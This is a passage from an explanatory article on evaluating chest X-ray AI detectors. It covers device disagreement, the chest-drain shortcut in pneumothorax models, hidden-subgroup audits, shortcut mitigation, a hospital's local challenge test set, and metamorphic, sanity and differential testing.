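| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| All | 10 | – | 20 out of 30 |

The pairs agree 67% of the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. The devices gave 10 flags in 30 readings, or one in three. If they flagged patients at random at that rate, two devices would both flag a patient with probability 1/3 × 1/3 and both leave the patient unflagged with probability 2/3 × 2/3, for a total agreement of 5/9, or 56%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.25.

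The Sheffield devices agreed about as well as these three imaginary ones. The researchers call that minimal agreement, but 0.24 would count as "fair" on the scale used in *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals*, so the number is more useful than the label. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* notes that different products often flagged different patients. The UK government gave 12 imaging networks in England £21 million in 2023 to deploy AI, and a patient's chance of being flagged could depend on which product the local network bought.

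However, kappa mixes the effects of threshold and ability. If two devices ranked all 5,235 patients in the same order, but one flagged the top 100 and the other the top 2,100, they would disagree about 2,000 patients. Their kappa would be about −0.15, lower than chance agreement would give. The researchers also grouped the models by specificity. They found minimal agreement among the low- and standard-specificity models and none among the high- and standard-specificity ones, but these groups still combine different settings.

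Most of the patients the devices flagged had no cancer, so kappa mainly measures how far the devices agreed on false alarms. A low kappa therefore doesn't mean that they missed different cancers.

### Whether a second device would help

The best device in Sheffield missed 16 of the 72 visible cancers. Suppose a hospital added a second device that finds half of all visible cancers, and acted whenever either device flagged a case. If the two devices' errors were unrelated, the second would find about eight of the 16, and together they would find 64 of the 72, or 89%. If both tended to miss the same tumours, the second might add only false alarms.

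The four tools in the Danish study shared many errors. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings*, the tools came from Annalise.ai, Milvue, Oxipit and Siemens Healthineers. The first three companies also had products in the Sheffield comparison, and both studies tested version 2.6 of Oxipit's ChestEye. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) includes six example X-rays from the Danish study. In a 71-year-old man with fibrosis (scarring) in both lungs, all four tools wrongly reported airspace disease, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. All four also mistook a skin fold on a 78-year-old man for a pneumothorax, the false alarm that the ACR's radiologists had warned about. In a 31-year-old woman with a long-lasting cough, all four missed a faint opacity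 beside the heart.

The clinical radiologists got all of these right. The researchers picked the examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how often four tools fail together. But the overall results suggest some kinds of X-ray were hard for every tool. Specificity for airspace disease was 85% to 96% when the X-ray was normal or showed a single finding, but 27% to 69% when it showed four or more findings. Sensitivity for vague airspace disease was 33% to 61%.

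Adding another of these tools would not have corrected the fibrosis or skin-fold errors, and two tools in agreement might have made a doctor more confident in the wrong answer. More training examples with reliable labels could help. The tools may also have erred because they analyzed only a single image, while the radiologists could consult earlier X-rays, side views and clinical notes. Scarring that looks the same as it did two years ago is unlikely to be a new pneumonia, but making that comparison requires the earlier X-ray.

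A second device can find additional cancers when its errors differ from those of the first. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) ran three models from LPIXEL on 1,847 Japanese screening X-rays that doctors had marked as suspected lung cancer. The models detected 65.8%, 62.5% and 77.3% of the lesions. Two of them found a lesion in the left lower lung of a 71-year-old man that the third missed, and only one found a very faint nodule in a 66-year-old man. Their errors still overlapped considerably. All three did worse on less visible lesions, with the sharpest drop for the faintest, and one model was a retrained version of another.

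The extra detections come with many more false marks. On X-rays of healthy people, the model with the highest detection rate made 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, and the next best made 81. A clinic that acted on every mark from either model would handle between 147 and 228 false marks per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the first human readers. Requiring both models to agree would reduce the false marks, but it would also discard every cancer that only one of them found.

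A radiologist may complement a device better than a second device does. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, a 2026 study of 353 nodules and masses on CT, two commercial systems had more trouble with large masses and lesions near the centre of the chest, while the radiologists had more trouble with faint, hazy nodules. Reading CT scans is a different task from reading X-rays, and the study had only 102 patients. But a tumour that collapses a lobe is usually central and often large, so hospitals have most reason to rely on the radiologist for this kind of cancer.

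## A pneumothorax detector that relied on the chest drain

In the NIH collection, most X-rays labelled pneumothorax show a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this problem in a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known research model trained on that collection.

A radiologist on the team looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The team scored the two groups separately:

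| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | – |

The overall AUC closely matched the one that CheXNet's developers had published, so anyone who repeated their test would have seen nothing wrong.

### Why the untreated patients fare worst

A drain is easy for a network to detect because it is a dense tube that looks much the same in every patient, while the edge of the lung in a pneumothorax may be only a thin line. Training rewards a high score on any X-ray labelled pneumothorax, whatever feature produces it. A network that responds to both the tube and the line will therefore score treated patients highly, but in untreated patients it can rely only on the line.

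Detection matters most for patients without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and has usually had the treatment that makes the condition harmless. If a hospital used such a model to sort its reading queue, the model would tend to move up patients whose doctors already knew about the pneumothorax and leave the others waiting.

### How an average hides a weak subgroup

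Overall sensitivity is an average of the subgroup sensitivities, weighted by how common each subgroup is among the patients with the disease. Suppose that N patients have a pneumothorax and that a share w of them have a drain. If the model's sensitivity is S<sub>d</sub> with a drain and S<sub>n</sub> without one, it flags wN × S<sub>d</sub> patients in one group and (1 − w)N × S<sub>n</sub> in the other. Dividing the total by N gives:

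overall sensitivity = w × S<sub>d</sub> + (1 − w) × S<sub>n</sub>

The invented figures below apply this to one model in two places. In the developer's test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces have a drain, compared with only 10% in an emergency department, where most patients have not yet been treated.

| Invented figures | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the model | 95% | 50% | – |
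| Pneumothoraces in the test set | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged in the test set | 760 | 100 | 860 (86%) |
| Pneumothoraces in the emergency department | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged in the emergency department | 95 | 450 | 545 (54.5%) |

The developer would report a sensitivity of 86%, and the emergency department would get 54.5% from the same model at the same threshold. Nobody could predict the lower figure from the 86%, even knowing what share of the pneumothoraces had drains, because the model's sensitivity for those without drains could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. It would be 30% if the model found every drained pneumothorax, and 100% if it found 82.5% of them.

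The smaller the subgroup, the less it affects the average. If 1% of patients with a disease belong to a subgroup and the model misses all of them, overall sensitivity falls by at most one percentage point.

AUC follows the same formula, as long as researchers compare each subgroup with the same healthy patients. The published figures don't quite fit, since 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 is 0.91, not 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used different healthy patients for each group, or the share of drains may have been lower in the cases behind the AUCs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) counts drains on 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax X-rays in the NIH collection's official test set. That share, 63%, would give an overall AUC of 0.88. Either way, the gap between 0.94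 and 0.77 remains.

### Drains in patients without a pneumothorax

A model that relies on drains should also raise false alarms when a patient has a drain but no pneumothorax, for example because the lung has re-expanded. Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues looked for this in 6,434 X-rays of patients lying flat, 1,652 of whom had a pneumothorax (*Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). They recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether the patient had a drain, then ran CheXNet and another research model on the images.

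CheXNet's AUC for a pneumothorax on one side of the chest was 0.765, lower than on the NIH images. The AUC was 0.722 when the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm and 0.818 when the gap was over 2 cm, so an average can also hide weaker performance on small pneumothoraces.

The drains had a larger effect. CheXNet's AUC rose to 0.875 for large, drained pneumothoraces against controls who had no drain. The models could not distinguish undrained pneumothoraces from controls who did have a drain, because the drain's influence was strong enough to cancel that of the disease. A more direct check is to edit the pneumothorax out of an image and keep the drain.

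Drained and undrained pneumothoraces were similar in size among the Munich patients in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), who made up about half of the earlier set. Of the pneumothoraces on one side, 40% of the drained and 41% of the undrained were under 1 cm, while 28% of the drained and 32% of the undrained were over 2 cm. This counts against a less worrying explanation for the difference in detection, which is that doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained and small ones are harder to see. Size may still matter more in other hospitals, since the Munich patients were all lying flat and many were severely ill.

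### Three ways to find hidden subgroups

The radiologist who noticed the missing drains was doing what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call error auditing, which means looking for patterns in a model's mistakes. Maiter and colleagues did the same with the cancers missed in Sheffield. An audit can reveal a problem that nobody expected, and it requires extra labels only for the patterns that look suspicious. But the reviewer has to recognise the pattern, which is hard when the subgroup is rare. Four collapsed lobes among 22 missed cancers are easy to notice, but a reviewer might overlook a single one.

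In schema completion, someone lists the subgroups that matter before the test and labels every test case accordingly, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for types of hip fracture. They also used it on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. Their model had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative cases were common, making up 43% of the abnormal X-rays, but only 60% of X-rays showing the disease were labelled "abnormal". The model had therefore trained on many worn joints labelled "normal".

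This approach gives a figure for every subgroup on the list, which a professional body could standardise. It misses any subgroup that nobody thought to list. Labelling is also slow, and a new treatment or device can make the list outdated.

Clustering automates part of the search by grouping X-rays that look similar to the network. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard method, k-means, in these steps:

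1. Run every test X-ray with a given label, such as pneumothorax, through the finished network, and save the list of numbers it computes just before the final score.
2. Choose a number of groups, k, and place k centres among these lists. Assign each X-ray to the nearest centre, move each centre to the average of its X-rays, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
3. Among the groups with more than 100 X-rays, find the two whose error rates differ most.
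4. Do this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5, and keep the pair of groups whose centres are farthest apart.
5. Have a person compare the two groups and work out what distinguishes them.

For pneumothorax, 84% of the X-rays in the low-error group had a chest drain, compared with 17% in the high-error group. A reviewer shown the two groups would probably have noticed the drains. On MURA, the method failed to separate the known subgroups. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, and degenerative disease appeared in 12% and 8%, respectively.

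Clustering can find a subgroup only if the network's internal numbers for that subgroup differ from those for other cases. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore variation that doesn't help it predict the label, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If that variation causes errors, the internal numbers may contain little trace of it.

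A newer method partly avoids this by taking its description of each image from a separate model. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) clusters images using descriptions from CLIP, a model trained on ordinary images and text, together with the predictions of the model under test. To check the method, the researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, each linked to the disease label in training, and treated only one as known. Splitting the results by the known mark missed most of the problem, but the clusters, computed without labels for either mark, recovered the model's true performance on the hidden subgroups.

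Real X-rays don't come with a list of the correct subgroups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied the method to a detector of enlarged hearts, using 223,228 X-rays. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups found by clustering, but only from 39% to 60% when they divided the test cases by recorded attributes such as age, race or the direction of the X-ray beam.

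The method itself produces part of that wider range. The clustering uses the model's predictions, so it tends to group X-rays with high scores together, and sensitivity in such a group will be high whatever the patients have in common. The group with a sensitivity of 98% had a specificity of 2%. It differed from the others mainly in that the model had called almost every X-ray in it positive, which doesn't describe a kind of patient a hospital could look out for.

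Other groups are harder to dismiss. Two consisted largely of X-rays with tubes and other support devices and had similar recorded attributes, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. None of the collection's more than 80 recorded attributes explained the difference. A radiologist would have to look at the images to find the cause, so clustering reduces the work of an audit but doesn't replace it.

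### A commercial model with no drop in undrained patients

CheXNet's training labels covered 14 conditions and did not include drains. Annalise.ai, an Australian company, trained its commercial software on 124 findings, including drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested whether this software avoided the problem. They used 2,557 X-ray examinations from an Australian radiology provider and a public US collection. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard with access to earlier and later images, reports and any CT reports.

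The researchers recalculated the AUC after excluding patients with drains, then after excluding those with air under the skin, and then after excluding those with fractures or removed ribs. They also scored the detector separately on patients who were not upright. The table gives the results for a simple pneumothorax, one that has not pushed the heart and windpipe to the other side.

| Patients included | Simple pneumothoraces | AUC |
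|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 |
| No fractures or removed ribs | 130 | 0.979 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 |

For tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind that pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, the AUC was 0.997 overall and 0.998 in patients without a chest drain. Only 49 patients had a tension pneumothorax, and 39 of them had no drain.

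Seah and colleagues counted a drop in AUC as clinically significant only if it exceeded 0.05. That margin is generous for a model this accurate, because a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the chance of ranking a healthy patient above a sick one. But the result did not depend on the margin, since the AUC for undrained patients was slightly higher than the overall AUC, and the confidence interval included a fall of at most 0.002. Even with only 65 cases, this is good evidence that the software could recognise an undrained pneumothorax in these images.

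The company funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for it, including one of the three radiologists who set the reference standard. Oakden-Rayner was also an author and declared no competing interests. A more important limitation is that the test patients came from the same population as the training patients, although no patient appeared in both sets. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* reports an outside test that gives some reassurance. Researchers ran the same version on 1,404 injured patients at a trauma centre, using CT as the reference standard, and the software identified pneumothorax better than the radiologists' reports did.

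Seah and colleagues attribute the result to the detailed labels. They note that AUC fell most in patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups without its own training label. They call this evidence circumstantial, and AUC may also have fallen because a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient lies flat.

The comparison also excludes patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. Because the AUC of 0.986 compares undrained pneumothoraces with undrained controls, it can't show whether a drain causes false alarms, which is where CheXNet failed in Munich.

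A later test of Annalise.ai's software, also funded by the company, did include those patients. Version 2.0 of its pneumothorax triage product had an AUC of 0.979, a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 92.0% on 985 X-rays from four US hospitals. But specificity was below 50% on X-rays that showed a drain, air under the skin or air in the middle of the chest, all of which often accompany a pneumothorax. Some of the false alarms may have been real pneumothoraces, because the radiologists who set the reference standard had only the X-ray and could have missed small ones.

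Even in these groups the AUC stayed above 0.90, probably because a drain raises the scores of patients both with and without a pneumothorax. The software can still rank drained patients fairly well among themselves, but many of those without a pneumothorax score above a threshold that suits everyone else. Training on a separate label for drains therefore seems to have protected untreated patients without removing the drain's influence. This failure is much safer than CheXNet's because doctors already know about a patient with a drain, though the extra alerts still take up their time.

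### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with written reports rather than with labels from a fixed list. Such a model can be used to detect pneumothorax without further training by measuring whether an X-ray is closer to the phrase "Chest Pneumothorax" or to "Chest No Findings". *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way on the NIH test set. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax cases had drains, on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value across thresholds and adjusts for how common the disease is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not score higher, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because it had ranked pneumothorax patients slightly worse than chance on another collection of X-rays.

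Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the five, MedCLIP, more closely. They left its image network unchanged and trained 17 simple classifiers on the numbers it computes at successive depths. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 for cases with drains and 0.812 for cases without, a much smaller gap than CheXNet's. Scores for patients with and without drains were similar through most of the network and diverged only in the last few blocks. This fits earlier experiments in which networks picked up small, localised shortcuts at late stages.

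The size of these gaps is uncertain because the drain labels are unreliable. For patients without a pneumothorax, both teams used drain labels from an automatic detector. Pedersen and colleagues checked five suspicious images from their analysis and found drains in three that the detector had labelled as drain-free. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but any such errors blur the comparison between patients with and without drains.

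### Attempts to remove the shortcut

One remedy is to show the network where the disease is. Rueckel and colleagues (the 2021 paper) had radiologists and trained students outline the pneumothorax on training images, and they built a network that learned to locate it as well as report it. Their Algorithm 1 had outlines for 47% of its pneumothorax cases, and Algorithm 2 had them for all. The researchers compared both with CheXNet on 3,062 of the Munich X-rays. These AUCs are for a pneumothorax on one side:

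| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The performance gap between drained and undrained patients shrank from 0.166 with Algorithm 1 to 0.061 with Algorithm 2, although Algorithm 2 trained on fewer images (75,067 versus 112,120). The drain still affected Algorithm 2's performance, especially when the pneumothorax was under 1 cm. The researchers suggest that this was because many small pneumothoraces were too thin to outline and so were left out of the training set.

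It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the outlines. Algorithm 2 also trained on images from more hospitals, and about 3% of its training images came from the hospital where the researchers tested it. Algorithm 1 did no better than CheXNet, which used no outlines and reached 0.778. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which developed the algorithms. Outlining is attractive because it could work against shortcuts nobody has identified. It directs training towards the disease, so developers don't have to specify what the model should ignore.

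Developers can target a shortcut directly once someone has identified it. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician asking a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 for a pneumothorax model that did not depend on drains. The NIH collection had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset and using it to label the collection. It then balanced the training cases across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, and added a penalty that discouraged the network from representing drains.

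Drain-free AUC rose in all five test sets, including from 0.701 to 0.898 on X-rays from Nagoya and from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR, a public competition set. On the internal test set, the share of false positives that occurred on X-rays with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no part. The model now did worse on patients with drains. At the default threshold it found 55% of their pneumothoraces, compared with 68% in patients without drains, and the agent's user guide advised against relying on it for patients who already had a drain. This trade-off is sensible for finding untreated patients but would be a poor one for checking whether a drain has worked.

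Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, correct the model's scores without changing the network. They argue that a model trained on images in which drains and pneumothorax tend to appear together learns a different starting probability of disease for patients with drains than for patients without them. The correction removes that difference. In its simplest form, it divides the odds implied by a patient's score by the odds of disease in that patient's group in the training data.

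For example, suppose that 75% of the training X-rays with a drain and 25% of those without one show a pneumothorax (invented figures). A drained patient with a score of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1, the same as the drained group overall, so the corrected odds are 1 to 1 and the score becomes 0.50. An undrained patient with a score of 0.40 has odds of 2 to 3, twice the undrained group's 1 to 3, so the corrected odds are 2 to 1 and the score becomes 0.67. The undrained patient now ranks higher because their original score was high for an X-ray without a drain.

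Kina and Petersen tested this on CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford, after arranging the training data so that 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the others did not. An ordinary network then had an AUC of 0.995 when only the pneumothorax patients had drains and 0.23 when only the other patients did. The second result is far worse than guessing, since the network scored a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one about 77% of the time. After correction, both figures were 0.73. The drop from 0.995 mostly reflects the loss of the drain as a clue rather than a loss of diagnostic ability.

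The network had therefore learned something about the disease itself, although its final scores did not show this. But the corrected figures come from a test set of 100 images, and the right adjustment can be hard to find. With MedSigLIP, a large medical image model, the correction raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.87 when the drain was misleading and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.76 when the drain was helpful, which suggests it overcorrected. To use the method, the hospital must also know whether each patient has a drain. An automatic detector could provide this information, but the one that Kina and Petersen trained for CheXpert had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 images, and they kept only its most confident labels.

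Correcting scores and rebalancing data both require someone to identify the shortcut. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to automate that step. They split the internal activity of a chest X-ray network into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without a pneumothorax. An AI agent looked at what each feature responded to and rated how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. It picked out chest drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image border. The researchers then trained the final classifier with a penalty for relying on these features.

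They trained on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, which made the task as hard as possible. Without the penalty, accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. Training the same classifier on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and the best versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that figure. The agent worked without drain labels, but the researchers used them to select the balanced set of images it scored and to tune the penalty. An accuracy of about 56% in the worst group is still too low for clinical use, and with only 25 test patients in each group, one patient changes the figure by four percentage points.

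## A hospital's test set of unusual chest X-rays

A hospital that buys a finished detector can't retrain it or rebalance its training data, and often sees only its outputs, but can still choose which X-rays to test it on. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Trillium Health Partners, a community hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, assembled 410 chest X-rays for this purpose. The team picked 160 of them because they were unusual, urgent or otherwise likely to cause errors.

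### Five steps to a local test set

The team first defined how the hospital would use the model. The model, made by an outside developer, looked for ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs, the lung lining and the middle of the chest, and gave a single yes-or-no answer for each X-ray. The hospital wanted to use it to decide which X-rays radiologists should read first, so a miss would delay the reading, but a radiologist would still do it.

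The second step was to choose the edge cases. Sanayei and colleagues say no list can be complete and that a cancer centre would choose differently from a community hospital. They chose poor-quality images, critical findings, unusual findings, X-rays with only one finding, and pneumothorax with and without a chest drain. They added a group of ordinary X-rays to measure general performance.

Third, they worked out how many X-rays each group needed. The calculation uses the sensitivity the developer leads the hospital to expect, here about 95%, and the lowest sensitivity the hospital would accept. The closer these two figures are, the more cases it takes to tell them apart. The hospital needs 10 abnormal cases for a minimum of 60%, 37 for 80%, and 203 for 90%. The team set a lower minimum for groups it expected to be harder, which also kept those groups small.

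To compile the set, the team searched old radiology reports for words such as "bullet", "congenital" and "suboptimal", and a radiologist checked the images chosen for the unusual groups. The ordinary group was the 250 most recent standard X-rays. A hospital without searchable reports could ask radiologists to save suitable cases as they come up. The team estimated that this would have produced over 80% of the set in six months and 96% in a year. Either way, the set can contain only findings that a radiologist noticed, so it would leave out a pneumothorax that everyone overlooked.

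The last step was to run the model, calculate its sensitivity in each group, and have a radiologist go through the errors.

### Results for four classifiers

The team also ran three research models, each trained on a different public collection of X-rays. The table shows the sensitivity of the outside developer's model with its 95% confidence interval, followed by the range for the research models.

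| Group | X-rays | Lowest acceptable sensitivity | Developer's model | Research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-rays | 250 | 85% | 75.2% (66.8–82.4%) | 52.8–70.9% |
| Poor quality | 40 | 60% | 80.0% (56.3–94.3%) | 60.0–80.0% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 80% | 52.5% (36.1–68.5%) | 37.5–50.0% |
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 20 | 80% | 60.0% (36.0–80.9%) | 50.0–75.0% |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 20 | 80% | 60.0% (36.0–80.9%) | 50.0–65.0% |
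| Unusual findings | 20 | 70% | 50.0% (27.2–72.8%) | 25.0–35.0% |
| Solitary findings | 20 | 70% | 50.0% (27.2–72.8%) | 15.0–35.0% |

The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. On the hospital's ordinary X-rays, sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points lower and specificity was 10.5 points lower, at 82.9%. The lower end of the interval was below the team's minimum in every group.

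Sensitivity was 52.5% for critical findings and 50% for both unusual and solitary findings. The paper's summary instead gives the gaps between these figures and the developer's 95.9%, which are 43.4 and 45.9 percentage points and are easy to mistake for sensitivities.

Solitary findings may be hard to detect partly because the model gives one answer per X-ray. If it catches any single abnormality half the time, it will flag an X-ray with two unrelated abnormalities 75% of the time, because it has two chances to catch one. A good result on ordinary patients, who often have several abnormalities, can therefore hide weak detection of each one.

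Some of the misses are debatable. The search terms for unusual findings included "mastectomy" and "bullet", and a model built for ten kinds of abnormality might reasonably not flag X-rays with these findings. The hospital's radiologists would still have called them abnormal, so the test measured how well the product fitted the hospital's purpose, which differs slightly from whether it worked as designed.

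That excuse doesn't apply to the most serious error, which was that all four models missed an obvious pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency). In another case, all three research models labeled an X-ray as normal even though the patient's heart pointed to the right instead of the left.

The developer's model found 12 of 20 pneumothorax cases with a drain and 12 of 20 without one. This shows no sign of the shortcut found in CheXNet, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the test could have missed a large difference. The set also had no patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, so it couldn't show whether drains cause false alarms.

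*Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), a later and much larger comparison, found the same weaknesses in research models. It tested ten model configurations on 466,135 X-rays from six countries. With thresholds set to catch 95% of cases, the best average specificity was about 37%. Several leading models did worse on X-rays from hospitals absent from their training data, and most did worse on abnormalities confined to one spot than on widespread ones.

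### How far a software unit test carries over

The Trillium set resembles a suite of unit tests in that each group of X-rays covers one situation and has a minimum result set in advance. However, unit tests can check a function whose right answer is defined for every input, such as the example in Carnegie Mellon University's teaching slides *Model Testing beyond Accuracy* that returns the day after a given date. Developers have no rules that give the right answer for every chest X-ray, which is why they train a network. A hospital can only write down partial requirements, such as "flag a collapsed lobe with a tumour behind it", and accept that even a good model will sometimes fail to meet them.

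A second difference is that one passed test proves less about a network than about a program. A programmer who checks the function on 28 February in one leap year learns about the other leap years too, because the program handles them all by the same rule. A network has no separate rule for collapsed lobes, so it may flag one and miss the next because the patient is larger or the lobe lies behind the heart. The test therefore needs many examples of collapsed lobes, and its result is the proportion that the network flags.

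A detector may give a label and a location as well as a score, so the pass rule has to specify which of these must be right and at what threshold. At Trillium, one research model flagged a patient with sickle cell disease because of a lung opacity that was not there, and missed the bone changes that the disease had caused. The yes-or-no pass rule counted this as correct. Another model reported both a lung lesion and "no finding" on the same X-ray, and the rule for combining its outputs counted this as a miss.

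Finally, the answer a test counts as correct may be wrong. *Trillium Health Partners Adult Posteroanterior Chest Radiograph External Test Set (2016–2020)* (Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) describes a far larger collection of consecutive X-rays from the same hospital group. A program extracted the labels from the written reports, and they matched manual labels 94% of the time. A perfect model scored against these labels would appear wrong on about 6% of cases, so nobody could use them to confirm a failure rate below 5%. A radiologist can check every image in a small set.

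### Results that should change and results that should not

Checking for a required finding is only one kind of test. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds for language models, each with an equivalent for X-rays. The failure rates are for a commercial model that classifies the sentiment of a text as positive or negative.

| What must hold | Example for text | Failure rate | Equivalent for a chest X-ray |
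|---|---|---|---|
| A required result | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% | The model flags a tumour behind a collapsed lobe |
| No change | Swapping one place name for another leaves the result the same | 20.8% | Two X-rays of one patient, taken minutes apart, get the same answer |
| Change in a known direction | Adding "You are lame" does not make the result more positive | 34.6% | The score for collapse does not fall as the collapse spreads |

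The last two kinds of test compare a model's outputs with each other, so they work without a reference standard. Software engineers call them metamorphic tests. A model can pass them and still be wrong, since a detector that never flags anyone passes every test in which the output should stay the same.

Some pairs come from real patients. *Aerated Lobar Collapse* (Haddad, Salame and Tack, 2023) describes a 40-year-old woman in critical care whose left lower lobe had collapsed. Two days after the first X-ray in the paper, her left upper lobe had collapsed as well. A detector that scores X-rays for collapse should score the later one at least as high as the first. Developers can also make pairs by altering an image, for example by rotating it slightly or covering the text in the corner.

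Someone has to check that the expected relation is medically true. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes basing each relation on a clinical guideline and validating it before use, although it deals with models that read patient records, not images. For a cancer detector, "a larger white area means a higher score" would be a bad rule, because a widespread lung infection produces a larger white area than a small tumour.

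### Sanity tests and differential tests

Sanity tests check whether a model still succeeds when success should be impossible. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise pancreatic cancer on CT scans. They then trained separate versions on scans with the pancreas cut out and on images that contained only noise. To make a noise image, they subtracted neighbouring slices of a scan so that the anatomy mostly cancelled out, then averaged patches of the remaining noise. They tested each version on the same kind of image it was trained on.

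| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Whole scan without the pancreas | 0.97 |
| Noise only | 0.98 |

The network did better when the images showed less of the disease, probably because the scans with and without cancer came from different public collections. The healthy patients' scans came from Philips and Siemens machines and the cancer patients' from General Electric machines, and the grain in an image can reveal which scanner made it. With 17 patients in the test set, the exact figures are uncertain, but noise alone should give an AUC of about 0.5.

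The noise result is easier to interpret, because cutting out a pancreas leaves a hole that may keep the outline of a tumour. Both results show that the data contained a shortcut. To check whether the network trained on whole scans used it, Mahmood and colleagues tested every version of the network on every kind of image. They concluded that the system failed all the sanity tests. Its performance also dropped on 116 patients who had all been scanned on one model of machine.

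A hospital can run a simpler version of the test on a commercial detector by covering the lungs on a set of X-rays, half of them from cancer patients, and comparing the two groups' scores. If the detector still separates the groups, it is using information from outside the lungs.

In differential testing, two systems get the same input, and a person investigates wherever their outputs disagree. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare runs of the same model on the same input, changing only the software that ran the model and the number of processors. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. This difference can change the model's answer when a score is close to the threshold.

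For one medical language model, the outputs differed on 25.5% of 48,622 examination questions. The evidence for images is weaker. Wang and colleagues searched for tiny pixel changes that left the answer correct on one processor but made it wrong on several others. They found such changes for 21% to 43% of images with two image-only models. This shows that such disagreements exist, but not how often they would affect an unaltered X-ray. Across these two models and three that combine images and text, running the most sensitive parts at higher precision cut the search's average success rate from 56% to 21%.

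A hospital should test the product as installed on its own computers and repeat the test after every update. It can also run the old and new versions on a month of recent X-rays and send the ones with different answers to a radiologist. This requires no labels in advance, but it would miss errors that both versions share. At Trillium, for example, four models gave the same wrong answer about the pneumomediastinum.

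### How many cases are enough

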